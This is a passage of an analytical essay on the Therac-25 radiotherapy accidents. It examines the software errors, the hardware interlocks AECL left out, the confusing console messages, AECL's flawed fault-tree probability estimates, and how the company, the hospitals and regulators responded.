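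The error could therefore go unnoticed through thousands of hours of use. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote in a 1987 paper, which Leveson and Turner quote, that both the Tyler and the Yakima faults required the operator to act within a very narrow window of time, and that testing was unlikely to find every error of that kind. He concluded that designers had to prevent catastrophic results when such errors did occur.

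*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) examines claims that a system's record of past use shows it is safe, and lists the overflow as one of two reported root causes of the Therac-25 accidents. It considers failures that need both particular conditions, such as one treatment or set of parameters, and a software error that appears only with some probability. By that reasoning, the only uses that tested Class3 were those in which someone pressed "set" while the turntable was in the wrong place. We can't tell from AECL's figure of 2,700 hours of use how many of those there were.

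The same paper discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed on its first flight in 1996. Engineers had reused software from Ariane 4, and the new rocket's greater horizontal acceleration crashed its computers. That software was running under new conditions, whereas the Yakima clinic was using its machine in the ordinary way and the dangerous coincidence was rare.

Still, this error would have been easier to find than the one at Tyler. Under the assumptions above, a tester who left the turntable in the field-light position and pressed "set" 766 times would have had a 95% chance of hitting the zero. At half a minute per press, that would have taken less than seven hours. *Medical Devices* says standard testing would most likely have missed the known errors. That is probably right, since a tester following a standard procedure would press "set" only a few times.

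Reading the code could also have revealed the overflow. A professor of computer engineering at the University of Toronto told Rose that his department routinely warned undergraduates about the risks of incrementing numbers in a program. The overflow was easier to spot than the Tyler error, which depended on how three routines worked together, because a reader only had to notice that the program kept incrementing a one-byte flag.

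### The repair

AECL changed the program so that each pass through Set-Up Test stored a fixed nonzero value in Class3:

```
Before:   Class3 = Class3 + 1      # 255 + 1 becomes 0
After:    Class3 = 1               # or any other fixed nonzero value
```

The flag then stayed on however many times Set-Up Test ran, and the housekeeper always checked the turntable.

AECL described the change as simple, but in February 1987 the director of the FDA's Division of Radiological Products wrote in an internal memo that, given past history, he was not convinced the software was free of other errors that could cause serious injury. He already knew of two more problems. After an operator typed "B", several of the normal editing keys acted as the return key and started the exposure. If the prescribed dose was below a preset value, the program substituted a figure from a "phantom table" without telling the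 operator.

The repair that AECL devised after Tyler could not have prevented the overflow. It dealt with Datent, the routine that missed a correction to the prescription, and Datent had finished its work before Set-Up Test began. At Yakima the operator had no typing error to correct. The prescription and the beam were both set for X-rays, but the turntable was in the wrong place. Both software errors led to the same hazard, an X-ray-strength beam with no filter in its path.

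The Yakima machine did not have the permanent repair for the Tyler error, because AECL was still working on it when the accident happened. On 3 February 1987, the company announced a software release that corrected both the Tyler and Yakima errors.

An AECL quality assurance manager told the FDA that the software and hardware changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the Yakima accident. That may be true of the changes as a whole, although Leveson and Turner do not report which one he had in mind. One likely candidate was a circuit that would stop the beam after a single pulse that was too strong. But the circuit relied on signals from the ion chambers, and there was no ion chamber in the field-light position, so his claim is hard to accept without more detail.

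### The three earlier accidents

The discovery at Yakima sent people back to the three overdoses of 1985. None of them has an established cause.

The Marietta patient was having a 10 MeV electron treatment near her collarbone. Rose describes a dime-sized mark on her chest, closer to the small, concentrated burn at Tyler than to the wide one at Yakima. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, immediately suspected an electron beam that the magnets had not spread. He stayed late one night trying to reproduce it, but whenever he changed part of the prescription at the console, the safety system shut off the beam. The Tyler error would fit the burn, and AECL had dealt with a problem with the up-arrow key at the same clinic earlier that year. But nobody recorded what the operator typed, and Still had no reason to think that his typing speed mattered.

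The first Yakima patient, in December 1985, developed parallel red stripes on her right hip. The staff suspected that the slots in the blocking trays had caused them, but someone had thrown the trays away by the time the staff recognised the reaction as abnormal. They learned that she slept on a heating pad and X-rayed it, but its wires did not match the stripes. They eventually recorded the cause as unknown.

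The striped burn of January 1987 led them to re-examine her case, and in February they concluded that the machine had overdosed her too. The stripes are good evidence that both beams passed through a slotted tray, but weaker evidence that the same software error was responsible, because any widely scattered beam might leave the same pattern. Her dose also appears to have been much lower, since the tissue under her skin did not die until six to eight months later.

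The case for a link is strongest at Hamilton. During a patient's 24th treatment there, the machine shut down after five seconds, displaying "H-tilt" and "no dose", and the operator pressed the key to proceed. The same thing happened each time until, after the fifth pause, the machine would not continue. The patient described an electric tingling shock in her hip. At Yakima in 1987, the machine also paused after five or six seconds, registered no dose and allowed the operator to try again. The missing dose readings are consistent with the turntable being in the field-light position, where nothing measured the beam.

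As soon as Miller heard about the overflow, he wrote that the same situation had probably occurred at Hamilton. This was in his notes of a conference call with AECL's quality assurance manager on 26 January 1987. AECL had blamed a faulty switch at Hamilton and altered the switches that reported the turntable's position, but Miller wrote that this "did not really solve the problem". Leveson and Turner agree that software was a more likely cause than a switch, but they treat the link to the overflow as speculation.

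The dose estimates don't show whether the same fault caused the Hamilton and Yakima accidents. Five firings at the strength AECL measured for Yakima would give 20,000 to 25,000 rads, more than the 13,000 to 17,000 that an AECL technician estimated for Hamilton. But the machines' starting pulse rates differed so much that the same fault could have produced either total.

Proving the cause would require a record of what the program was doing when the beam came on, and the Therac-25 kept none. Leveson and Turner point out that without one, investigators cannot tell whether a sensor gave a wrong reading, the software gave a wrong command or a part briefly failed. Other undiscovered timing errors could have produced the same symptoms. AECL had also changed both the switches and the software that read them long before it found the overflow.

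## Why nothing else stopped the beam

The two known software errors could each hurt someone only if the beam then came on and stayed on long enough to do damage. The Therac-25 had interlocks and dose monitors that should have prevented this, and its operators had a console, a camera and an intercom. The records of four accidents (Hamilton, the two at Tyler, and Yakima in 1987) are good enough to show how most of these failed.

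### The interlocks AECL left out

Makers of dual-mode accelerators traditionally used electromechanical interlocks to keep the beam off until the turntable and its equipment were in the right place, according to *Turntable Positioning*, another sidebar to the 1993 article. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam, none of which needed the computer. On the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of them with software checks.

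AECL did keep some protective hardware. The treatment unit had an interlock system that cut the power when equipment malfunctioned. But at Tyler, and at Yakima in 1987, the equipment did what the program commanded, so there was no malfunction to trigger the system. Even this system was connected to the computer, which monitored the interlocks and blocked, paused or suspended the treatment, depending on the fault.

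The three switches sent the turntable's position to the computer as a three-bit code. While investigating the Hamilton accident, AECL found that one broken connection could make this code ambiguous. It also found that the plunger that locked the turntable in place could extend when the turntable was far out of position, giving the computer a second false signal. So even when the software checked the turntable's position, it relied on unreliable data.

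Leveson and Turner suggest that some companies were dropping hardware interlocks at the time because they thought them not worth the expense, and others because they trusted software more than hardware. They were describing a trend across industry, and no document shows which reason mattered more at AECL. The decision had some logic, since a computer can check many more conditions than a few switches can, and every extra device can break and interrupt treatment.

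One program now both set up the machine and checked the set-up. Leveson and Turner argue that engineers should count all of a system's software as a single component, and that no dangerous machine should depend on one component. By that standard, the Therac-25 had very little protection against a fault in its program, despite its dozens of checks.

At least one customer, a clinic in Vancouver, had added an interlock to its Therac-25 that checked the current from the electron gun. When the machine's users met in 1986, AECL called this device redundant, and the users disagreed. The current differs by a factor of about 100 between the two treatments, so the interlock might well have caught the mismatch at Tyler. That would depend on the limits the clinic had set, which the published account does not include.

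### The same error in Chicago

Frank Borger's Therac-20 in Chicago is the closest thing to a test of what the hardware missing from the Therac-25 would have done. Its protective circuits kept the beam off, so the same editing error only blew fuses and tripped breakers, as it had since the centre acquired the machine. Borger reported this to the FDA, which warned other Therac-20 users in late 1986.

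The comparison suggests that a circuit independent of the computer was enough to make the Tyler error harmless, with no change to the software, the screen or the operators' training. It also suggests that the error was more common than the number of accidents implies. At Tyler it caused two overdoses in just over two years. In Chicago the fuses could blow three times in a week when new students were at the keyboard, although other faults may have caused some of those failures.

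The comparison with the Therac-20 covers only one circuit and one error. Nobody reported looking for the Yakima counter error on a Therac-20. A turntable interlock should have blocked the Yakima accident too, but that is an inference from the design, not from what happened in Chicago. The Therac-20 and Therac-25 also differed in energy, beam path and parts of their software. Because the Therac-20's beam never came on, nobody could measure the dose that the error seen in Chicago would have delivered there.

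Older machines with hardware protection could also overdose patients. In 1988 a Sagittaire, the French machine on which the Therac-20 was based, overdosed a patient being treated for prostate cancer in Rotterdam. *Rotterdam radiotherapy accident, 1988* (Johnston, 2008) reports that parts of the skin on his chest, head and upper arm received 1,000 to 2,000 rads. Investigators reconstructed the accident and concluded that radiation leaking at 400 rads a minute could account for the overdose. At that rate it would have taken two and a half to five minutes, whereas the Therac-25 delivered ten times as much in under a second.

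*Accidental Overexposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Białystok* (IAEA, 2004) describes a February 2001 accident in Poland that came closer to the Therac-25 pattern. A fuse had failed in the power supply to the beam monitors, so the dose rate was high while the display showed less than normal. A second device should have revealed the problem, but a diode in the interlock chain had also broken. IAEA training material describes two patients who felt burning during treatment. No software error was involved. Hardware interlocks can fail unnoticed, but they have the advantage of seldom failing for the same reason as the equipment they guard.

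The Therac-20's interlocks protected patients but also hid the software's faults, which is De Florio's main point about the case in *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016). Because nobody was hurt, people assumed the software had no faults, and AECL reused it in the Therac-25, which lacked the interlocks. De Florio adds that the Therac-25 had no self-test to check for the hardware the old code relied on.

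The mechanism he describes is real, and the blown fuses in Chicago are good evidence for it, since they went unexplained until the Tyler accidents gave Borger a reason to look. But his historical account goes further than the documents do. He writes that nobody fed the Therac-20's failures back into the Therac-25's design, although it isn't known whether any had occurred by the time AECL borrowed the code. AECL's quality assurance manager did not know about the borrowing, so it is hard to say that the company relied on the Therac-20's good record when it decided to reuse the code.

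### Six units out of 202

The machine measured its own output with ion chambers on the turntable. Radiation strips electrons from the gas inside a chamber, and the charge that collects indicates the dose until the beam is intense enough to saturate the chamber. *System Safety*, a page of Computing Cases' teaching material on the accidents, explains that each chamber could measure only the range expected from its own beam. At Tyler the turntable was in the electron position, so a beam of X-ray strength went through the chamber meant for the much weaker electron beam.

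On 21 March 1986, the console showed 6 monitor units, the machine's measure of dose, out of the 202 the operator had requested. The prescription was 180 rads, so 6 units would have been about 5 rads. Later simulations of the accident produced at least 16,500 rads.

Six units may have been roughly what a saturated chamber could count before the beam shut off. A sample screen that Leveson and Turner reproduce shows a prescription of 200 units at 200 units a minute. At that rate, one unit takes 0.3 seconds, which is about how long the beam stayed on. Six units in that time would be several times the chamber's normal rate, assuming the Tyler treatment used an ordinary dose rate. The console therefore gave a fair picture of how briefly the treatment had run, but it didn't show how much radiation the machine had emitted.

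The 0.3 seconds came from the machine's check for a beam that was too strong, which monitored the size of the pulses from the ion chambers and cut the high voltage only after three high readings in a row. This was quick enough for an ordinary fault. A beam at twice its proper strength would give the patient perhaps two rads before it stopped. But AECL measured 25,000 rads when it re-created the Tyler fault. To keep that dose down to the usual 200 rads, the machine would have had to stop the beam within about 2.4 milliseconds.

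If this check ended the exposures at Tyler, as the timing suggests, then the machine did detect that the beam was too strong. Leveson and Turner write that it could not detect that a massive overdose had occurred. That is true of the total dose, which was the figure the operator saw. Her only sign of the high pulses was a numbered malfunction message that could mean the dose was either too high or too low.

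Saturation explains the Hamilton accident less well, because the console there showed "no dose" after every attempt, whereas the saturated chamber at Tyler still counted a few units. A turntable in the field-light position, which would leave no chamber in the beam's path, fits better. This account is incomplete because the machine also displayed "H-tilt", an error about the beam's symmetry, and it is unclear what could have measured the symmetry with no chamber in place.

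### Pause, suspend and the "P" key

When the Therac-25 detected a fault, it could stop in two ways. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset of the machine. After a "treatment pause", the operator could press "P", for proceed, to resume treatment with the same prescription and machine settings. The operator could do this up to five times before the machine suspended the treatment.

According to Computing Cases, the feature existed because the beam was regularly a little out of tune, and without a quick way to resume, each of these stops would have meant setting up the patient's treatment again. It says the software allowed another attempt when the dose was slightly off or when the chamber registered hardly any beam, and required a full reset when the dose was badly wrong. That rule is sensible as long as the measurement is right, but when the chamber was saturated or absent, the software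 treated the worst overdoses as minor faults.

The messages did not distinguish minor faults from serious ones. Some consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which identified a channel that carried signals between the machine and the computer. According to an FDA memorandum quoted in *The Operator Interface*, the operator's manual did not mention these codes. The maintenance manual listed them without explaining them. Neither manual, according to the memorandum, indicated that a malfunction could put a patient at risk. The program also gave no warning when the ion chambers had saturated.

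Operators saw these messages often. A therapist at one clinic reported that on some days the machine stopped an average of 40 times because of dose-rate faults, which staff attributed to underdosing. At the 1986 meeting, users discussed faults that did leave patients 10 to 30 per cent short of their dose. Operators therefore had good reason to believe a console that showed too little radiation.

The operator in one of the overdose accidents testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, since most of them had nothing to do with the patient's safety. A technician would fix the problem, or the physicist would realign the machine. In training she had learned that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. Proceeding after a pause was the normal procedure and had been the right thing to do every time before, so it would be unfair to call her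 careless.

### Five attempts at Hamilton

The Hamilton accident of July 1985 is the clearest example of what this routine could do. The Ontario Cancer Foundation's clinic had been using its Therac-25 for more than six months when it treated a 40-year-old woman with cervical cancer. When the machine first shut down, it displayed "H-tilt", "no dose" and "treatment pause".

As far as the operator could tell, the patient had received nothing and still needed her treatment. The operator pressed "P" four times, and the machine suspended the treatment after the fifth pause. A hospital technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. According to one Therac-25 operator, none of this was unusual.

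The woman had complained of burning in her hip. The clinic did not suspect an overdose until she came back three days later for her next treatment with pain and severe swelling. It then took the machine out of service, and she went into hospital the following day.

AECL estimated that she received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. If the beam fired on each of the five attempts and delivered about the same dose each time, she received 2,600 to 3,400 rads per attempt. Had the machine suspended the treatment after the first fault, her dose would then have been about a fifth as large, but still at least thirteen times that of a usual treatment.

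### Outside the treatment room

The Tyler operator could see and hear her patients only through a camera and an intercom. In March, when neither was working, she pressed "P" while Ray Cox was trying to get up, and the beam fired a second time. In April the intercom was working, and she heard Verdon Kidd and went in to him without firing again. The two treatments were otherwise so alike that the intercom probably prevented a second firing in April.

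A working intercom could not have prevented the first firing, which was over before anyone could react, and one firing was enough to kill Kidd. The intercom also worked at Yakima in 1987, but the operator heard nothing from the patient until after the second firing.

The patients knew at once that something was wrong. When the woman at Marietta told the technician "You burned me", the technician replied that this was not possible. Her oncologist at first attributed the redness to her disease or to a normal reaction to treatment, and her doctors kept sending her for sessions on the same machine. The head of radiation oncology there later explained that they had never seen an overdose of that size. At Tyler, the hospital's physicist checked the machine's calibration after Cox's treatment and correctly found nothing wrong with it. The fault appeared only after a particular sequence of keystrokes,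 which a calibration check does not include.

Leveson and Turner conclude that patients' reactions were the only real sign of how serious the problem was. They also write that nobody can expect operators to check what software is doing without giving them a way to detect its errors.

### How much the interface mattered

People disagree about how much the console contributed to the accidents. The first lesson in a 1987 paper by Ed Miller of the FDA was that making a machine as easy as possible to use may conflict with making it safe. Leveson and Turner, who report this, wrote that the interface had attracted a lot of attention but was "really a side issue in the accidents".

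Their evidence is hard to reconcile with that phrase, since their sidebar lists the return-key shortcut as a factor in several of the accidents. Leveson's later version in *Medical Devices* includes "safe versus friendly user interfaces" among the causal factors, alongside overconfidence in software and weak engineering. She writes there that it was unrealistic to drop the repeated typing and assume operators would still check every value before pressing return.

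Part of the disagreement comes from treating the interface as one thing. The return-key shortcut helped to cause the Tyler accidents by making such fast corrections possible. The unexplained messages and the "P" key did not help cause the first firing in any accident, but they affected how many firings followed. The table shows the four accidents with enough information to separate the first firing from the later ones. The Hamilton figures use the earlier assumption of five equal firings.

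| Accident | What the console showed | Firings | Estimated dose per firing (rads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton, July 1985 | "H-tilt", "no dose" | 5 | 2,600–3,400 |
| Tyler, March 1986 | "Malfunction 54", 6 of 202 units | 2 | 16,500–25,000 |
| Tyler, April 1986 | "Malfunction 54" | 1 | About 25,000 |
| Yakima, January 1987 | No new dose; after the second firing, "flatness" | 2 | 4,000–5,000 |

In all four cases the first firing alone was a massive overdose. Clear error messages and a compulsory reset would not have helped Kidd, who was hit once. They might have helped the Hamilton patient a great deal, and would have halved the dose at Yakima. At Tyler in March they would probably have spared Cox the second firing, or at least made it harmless, because a reset would have made the program reload the beam settings from the corrected prescription, while pressing "P" kept the wrong ones.

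AECL's first measure after Tyler was to disable the up-arrow key, which changed the interface but left the software and the hardware as they were. Nine months later the second Yakima patient received his overdose in a treatment that involved no editing. A hardware interlock on the turntable would have been relevant at Yakima, and scanning circuits like the Therac-20's would have covered Tyler, regardless of what the operators typed or the screen showed.

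Leveson and Turner have the better case about what would have prevented the accidents, but "side issue" is too dismissive a description of what happened to the patients. At Hamilton, by the estimate above, the patient received four-fifths of the dose after the machine had stopped once.

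## The safety analysis that left out the software

In March 1983, a few months after the Therac-25 came on the market, AECL carried out a safety analysis to estimate how likely the machine was to hurt someone. The analysis used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a harmful event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. AECL had by then moved many of the machine's safety functions into a single program, but the analysis apparently left out errors in that program.

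### AND gates and OR gates

An analyst builds a fault tree from the top down, starting with the event to prevent, such as a dangerously strong pulse of radiation. The analyst lists its immediate causes below it, then the causes of those, until each branch ends in something simple enough to have a known probability, such as a resistor failing. OR gates and AND gates connect the levels. An OR gate means any one of the lower events is enough to cause the upper one, while an AND gate means all of them have to happen.

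Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a manual for NASA engineers, give these formulas for an event Q with two possible causes, A and B:

```
OR gate:    P(Q) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)
AND gate:   P(Q) = P(A) × P(B, given that A has happened)
```

An OR gate roughly adds the probabilities of two rare causes, because the chance of both happening together is usually tiny. An AND gate multiplies the probabilities if the causes are independent. If two independent parts each fail once in 1,000 uses, they cause trouble about twice in 1,000 uses under an OR gate and once in a million under an AND gate.

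Multiplying the probabilities gives a badly wrong answer if the causes are not independent. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a container for bringing samples back to Earth, which must fail no more than once in ten million times. It has three rubber seals, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the seals fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But if one seal failure in ten comes from something that affects all three at once, such as cold, the chance of losing the sample is 1 in 10,000, and the third seal adds almost no protection.

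On the Therac-20, the editing error could overdose a patient only if a protective circuit also failed. In a fault tree, this is an AND gate with independent causes. The Therac-25's software checks were not independent of the code they checked, so a single mistake could make both fail.

### AECL's three assumptions

Leveson and Turner list the assumptions from AECL's final report on the analysis:

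1. Extensive testing, on a simulator and on treatment machines in the field, had reduced programming errors. The analysis did not include any that remained.
2. Software does not degrade through wear, fatigue or copying.
3. When a computer makes an error in running a program, the cause is either faulty hardware or a random disturbance from alpha particles (a type of radiation) or electromagnetic noise.

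The second assumption, that software does not wear out, is true, but a program that never wears out still has the errors it was written with, and they appear whenever the input and timing trigger them. The third assumption leaves out the possibility that the computer runs its program correctly but the program itself is wrong, which is what happened at Tyler.

The tree did include the computer. AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, under an OR gate for the wrong beam energy. It gave "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 250 million. AECL justified neither figure. In *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25*, Huff thinks the figures probably reflect the remote chance of a random electronic error, which would fit the third assumption.

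The published account gives no units for this probability. If AECL meant the chance per treatment, a Therac-25 would select the wrong mode once in 250 million treatments. If it meant the chance per hour, the machine would do so once in about 28,500 years of continuous running.

Stamatelatos and colleagues call probabilities of 10⁻⁹ or lower "fictitious" and take them as a sign that the analyst has missed more likely ways for the event to happen. They wrote this nineteen years after AECL's analysis, and they were referring to the event at the top of a fault tree. A single narrow cause lower in the tree can reasonably have a smaller probability. But a box labelled "Computer selects wrong energy" ought to cover every way the computer could do so.

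### Adding one more box

An example shows how much the omission mattered. It combines AECL's two computer figures under one OR gate, treating them as probabilities per treatment, and adds a programming error that sets the machine up wrongly once in a million treatments. That error rate is invented and, given what happened later, generous to AECL.

| Cause | Without programming errors | With one programming error |
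|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault makes the computer select the wrong mode | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Hardware fault makes the computer select the wrong energy | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Programming error | Left out | 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | About 4 × 10⁻⁹ | About 10⁻⁶ |

The new total is 250 times the old one, and the programming error accounts for 99.6 per cent of it, so making the hardware a thousand times more reliable would barely reduce the total.

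An independent interlock, such as a microswitch that also had to fail before the beam could come on, would greatly reduce the calculated risk. *Medical Devices* gives 10⁻⁵ as a typical probability of failure for a microswitch. The programming error and the switch would sit under an AND gate, so their joint contribution would fall to 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹¹.

The advice from the fault tree hardly depends on the true probability of a programming error, which AECL could fairly have said nobody knew in 1983. Whether it was one in a million or one in ten thousand, the program accounts for most of the total probability, and a hardware interlock is the obvious remedy.

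### A rough check against Tyler

Ray Cox's prescription at Tyler was 6,000 rads in doses of 180, or about 33 sessions. If each of the clinic's 500 or so patients had that many, the clinic gave about 16,500 treatments. In two of them, the machine fired with the beam set for one mode and the turntable for the other. That is about one in 8,000, or about 30,000 times AECL's figure for the wrong mode, if AECL meant the chance per treatment.

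This estimate is crude because the number of patients is a minimum, many of them probably had shorter courses of treatment, and two accidents are too few to give a precise rate. Tyler was also an unlucky clinic. But even if the other ten Therac-25s had each given as many treatments as Tyler's without this error, the rate would still be about one in 90,000, nearly 3,000 times AECL's figure.

AECL's figure is also far too low if it is read as a rate per hour. A machine that ran eight hours a day, five days a week, for two years would have logged about 4,000 hours, which works out to one accident every 2,000 hours. AECL's figure implies one every 250 million hours.

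### What testing and reuse could show

AECL's first assumption depended on testing. If all 2,700 hours of use passed without a dangerous error, and such errors occurred at a steady rate, standard statistics would support a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that they happened less than once in about 900 hours. To support a rate of one in 250 million hours, AECL would have needed about 750 million hours without such an error.

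The company may also have relied on the record of its older machines. According to Huff, the analysts assumed that the software had no design problems because much of it came from the Therac-6 and Therac-20, which had run for years without detectable errors. The assumptions in AECL's report mention only testing and field conditions, but the first Therac-25 went into use in 1983, so most of the field experience by March of that year probably came from earlier machines.

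The records of the Therac-6 and Therac-20 could not have justified the assumption. The Therac-6 produced only X-rays, so no operator had ever changed its prescription from X-rays to electrons. Operators could make that change on the Therac-20, but its hardware hid the software's mistakes.

Leveson and Turner call it naive to assume that reused software is safer because people have used it a lot, and suggest that rewriting it entirely to get a clean, simple design may often be safer. AECL disagreed, and in its final safety report described a complete rewrite as neither necessary nor advisable. Its position had some merit, since new code brings new errors, while years of use expose the common errors in old code. That is a good reason to reuse software when the new system depends on it no more than the old one did, but the Therac-25 depended on its software far more than either earlier machine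 did.

### Reliable and unsafe

By the rough count above, the Tyler machine matched the beam to the turntable in 99.99 per cent of treatments, but two patients died. *Medical Devices* says AECL wrongly assumed that the software was safe because it was reliable. The Therac-20 in Chicago was unreliable but safe, since the same error often stopped the machine but never hurt anyone.

Engineers had reasons to treat reliability as a stand-in for safety. In her 2017 retrospective, Leveson explains that designers of electromechanical systems could test them almost exhaustively and remove the design errors before anyone used them. The remaining failures were random ones that occurred as parts wore out, so a machine whose parts seldom failed was usually safe. A fault tree based on the failure rates of parts suits that kind of machine, but no part failed in this way at Tyler.

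Leveson writes that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, meaning that the program did what its designers asked but they had asked for the wrong thing. The Therac-25 is an awkward example for this argument because its accidents involved coding errors, which she and Turner noted in 1993 was unusual. Code that did what the programmer intended would have spared both Tyler patients, so in this case more reliable software would also have been safer.

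The reliability of the Therac-25's software is hard to state exactly because engineers measure reliability against a specification, and in 1986 an FDA reviewer complained of an apparent lack of documentation of AECL's software specifications.

### The microswitch at Hamilton

After the Hamilton patient was injured in July 1985, AECL looked for the cause in the hardware but could not reproduce the malfunction. Its engineers suspected that one of the three microswitches reporting the turntable's position had failed briefly. They wired in the fault conditions they thought the accident required and found that the position signal could mislead the computer.

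These weaknesses were real, but they did not show that a switch had failed during the treatment. AECL's quality assurance manager later testified that the company could not reproduce the switch failure and that its tests were "inconclusive". In its final report to the FDA, AECL wrote that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident".

The company was much more confident about the repair. It changed the position signal so that the computer could still read it correctly if any one switch failed, and it had the software check whether the turntable was still moving. It then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

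Leveson and Turner could only guess where this figure came from. They suggest that AECL may have started from the typical failure probability of a microswitch, 10⁻⁵, and combined it with the other interlocks under an AND gate. One simple calculation gives exactly five orders of magnitude. If one failed switch was enough to cause the hazard in the old design, the hazard's probability was about 10⁻⁵. If the new design needed two switches to fail independently, the probability was 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰.

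Even if that calculation were right, it would show only how much less likely the switches were to give the computer wrong information. If a programming error with a probability of 10⁻⁴ were added under the same OR gate, the total would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ before the repair and 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ after it. The improvement would shrink from a factor of 100,000 to about nine per cent.

The repair also led AECL to drop a safeguard. After the accident, it had told the clinics to check the turntable's position by eye before each treatment. This was tedious, but it did not depend on the switches or the program. Once AECL had modified the machines, it told the clinics they could return to normal procedures.

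### The stripes at Yakima

AECL modified the Therac-25 at Yakima on 5 and 6 September 1985, and a letter containing the five-orders claim followed on 16 September. In December a woman being treated there developed red stripes on her right hip. Her treatments continued until 6 January 1986 because the staff did not recognise the reaction as abnormal until January or February. They ruled out chemotherapy as the cause because it should have affected the other treated areas too and would not have left stripes.

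The hospital wrote to AECL on 31 January. On 24 February the company's technical support supervisor replied that neither a machine malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the damage, and gave two pages of technical reasons. He added that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although AECL had known about the Hamilton patient for seven months. According to *Medical Devices*, the company did not investigate, and its evidence that the machine could not have caused the burn included the assessment showing an improvement of five orders of magnitude.

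A year later, the hospital's physicist explained that the staff had not believed the woman had received an overdose, because AECL had installed additional safety devices. He quoted the letter of 16 September and correctly converted its claim into an improvement of 10,000,000 per cent. With such an improvement, he wrote, they did not believe that the accelerator could have malfunctioned.

The number was only part of what misled them. They could not examine the machine's software, and AECL had told them that nobody else had reported such an injury. But the physicist singled out the number, which was AECL's estimate of the risk from the position switches. He mistook it for the risk of an overdose.

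The cause of the woman's injury is still unknown, so her injury does not prove that the September repair had failed. The second Yakima accident, in January 1987, is better evidence. The same machine had its improved switches by then, but the program skipped the position check, so how well the switches worked made no difference. Checking the turntable's position could have prevented the overdose.

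AECL was still making such claims in September 1986, when it told the FDA that the changes it was planning after the Tyler accidents improved safety "by many orders of magnitude".

### The second analysis

AECL analysed the machine again in 1987 and 1988, after the FDA made a safety analysis a condition of approving its repairs. According to the sidebar *Safety Analysis of the Therac-25* in Leveson and Turner (1993), the new analysis counted any combination of software faults as a single event, so it gave no credit for the program's own checks if the program caused a problem. Leveson and Turner call this reasonable and conservative, and it deals with the lack of independence between the program and its checks.

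AECL also gave every software event the same failure rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on the software's past performance. If the 1983 figures were also hourly, the new rate was 25,000 times the 1983 figure for the wrong mode and ten million times the figure for the wrong energy. Leveson and Turner objected that a single rate for every software error made no more sense than a single rate for every fault in a car. AECL's analysts acknowledged that the results of many of their fault trees depended on the rate they had chosen.

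Because the software was so hard to quantify, AECL hired an outside consultant to read the code behind the most dangerous functions. He found no path through the code that would make beam scanning or energy selection fail. But the code was complex and used many variables, and his time was limited, so the inspection could not provide much confidence in either function. AECL decided to fit both with interlocks that did not depend on the computer. The 1983 fault tree had given energy selection a failure probability of one in 100 billion.

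### Numbers in later practice

In 2017 Leveson wrote that many industries, perhaps most, still made the same kind of assumptions in their risk assessments. Analysts left out what was hard to quantify, such as inadequate software requirements, and engineers still replaced hardware interlocks with software. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over thirty years, the people in charge had concluded from a probabilistic assessment that the accident could not happen. She also argued that anyone who knew enough about a particular software flaw to estimate its probability would know enough to fix it.

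Her experience is striking, but accident reports are a biased sample. They include every assessment that proved badly wrong and none that helped engineers prevent an accident. Her main example of a better approach is the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, which accepts only evidence that someone can verify and so excludes predicted probabilities. In its first 54 years, the Navy lost no submarine covered by the programme, after losing one every three years on average before that. The record is impressive, but the ban on probabilities was only one part of a strict programme.

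NASA's history suggests the opposite. Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that an early calculation gave the Apollo moon programme such a low chance of success that NASA turned away from quantitative risk analysis and relied on qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. They credit fault trees and related methods with finding weaknesses that some of the best experts had missed.

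They also show that a fault tree can include software. In their example of an imaginary computer system, the program has a 3 per cent chance of failing during a mission, far more than the human operator's 0.1 per cent. But they assume the 3 per cent, which is the practice Leveson objects to.

AECL's second safety analysis was useful even though its probabilities were poorly supported. By searching systematically for single faults that could seriously injure someone, the company identified which parts of the code to inspect. But the 10⁻⁴ probability it assigned to software errors had little more evidence behind it than the 10⁻¹¹ in the first analysis. AECL added the two hardware interlocks because it still could not be sure the code was safe after an expert had reviewed it.

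## How the manufacturer, hospitals and regulators responded

### One phone call from Marietta

The first warning reached AECL in June 1985, when Tim Still, a physicist at the Kennestone Regional Oncology Center in Marietta, Georgia, phoned the company. His 61-year-old patient, whom a timeline on Open Textbooks names as Katherine Yarbrough, was having the lymph nodes near her collarbone treated after surgery for breast cancer. She had felt a "tremendous force of heat" when the beam came on, and over the following weeks her shoulder froze and layers of skin came off. Still asked whether the Therac-25 could run in electron mode without spreading the beam, and three days later AECL's engineers called back to say that it could not.

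The question was the right one, because a concentrated electron beam hit the two Tyler patients the following spring. Leveson and Turner argue that the call alone should have prompted a thorough investigation. AECL might not have found the fault, because nobody had recorded what the operator typed, but it would have had a record of a suspected overdose when other hospitals began to ask.

Yarbrough sued the hospital and AECL that autumn. Leveson and Turner date the suit to 13 November 1985 in their text and to October in their timeline, while Open Textbooks gives 18 November. Accounts also conflict on the more important question of when AECL learned of the suit. Its quality assurance manager told the FDA in August 1986 that the company had received the suit in March 1986 and had heard nothing of the accident before then, apart from "some rather odd questions" from Still. Fritz Hager, the Tyler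 physicist, heard from Still that the hospital had told AECL about the suit informally and that the official notice arrived in November 1985. An FDA reviewer also put the official notice in November.

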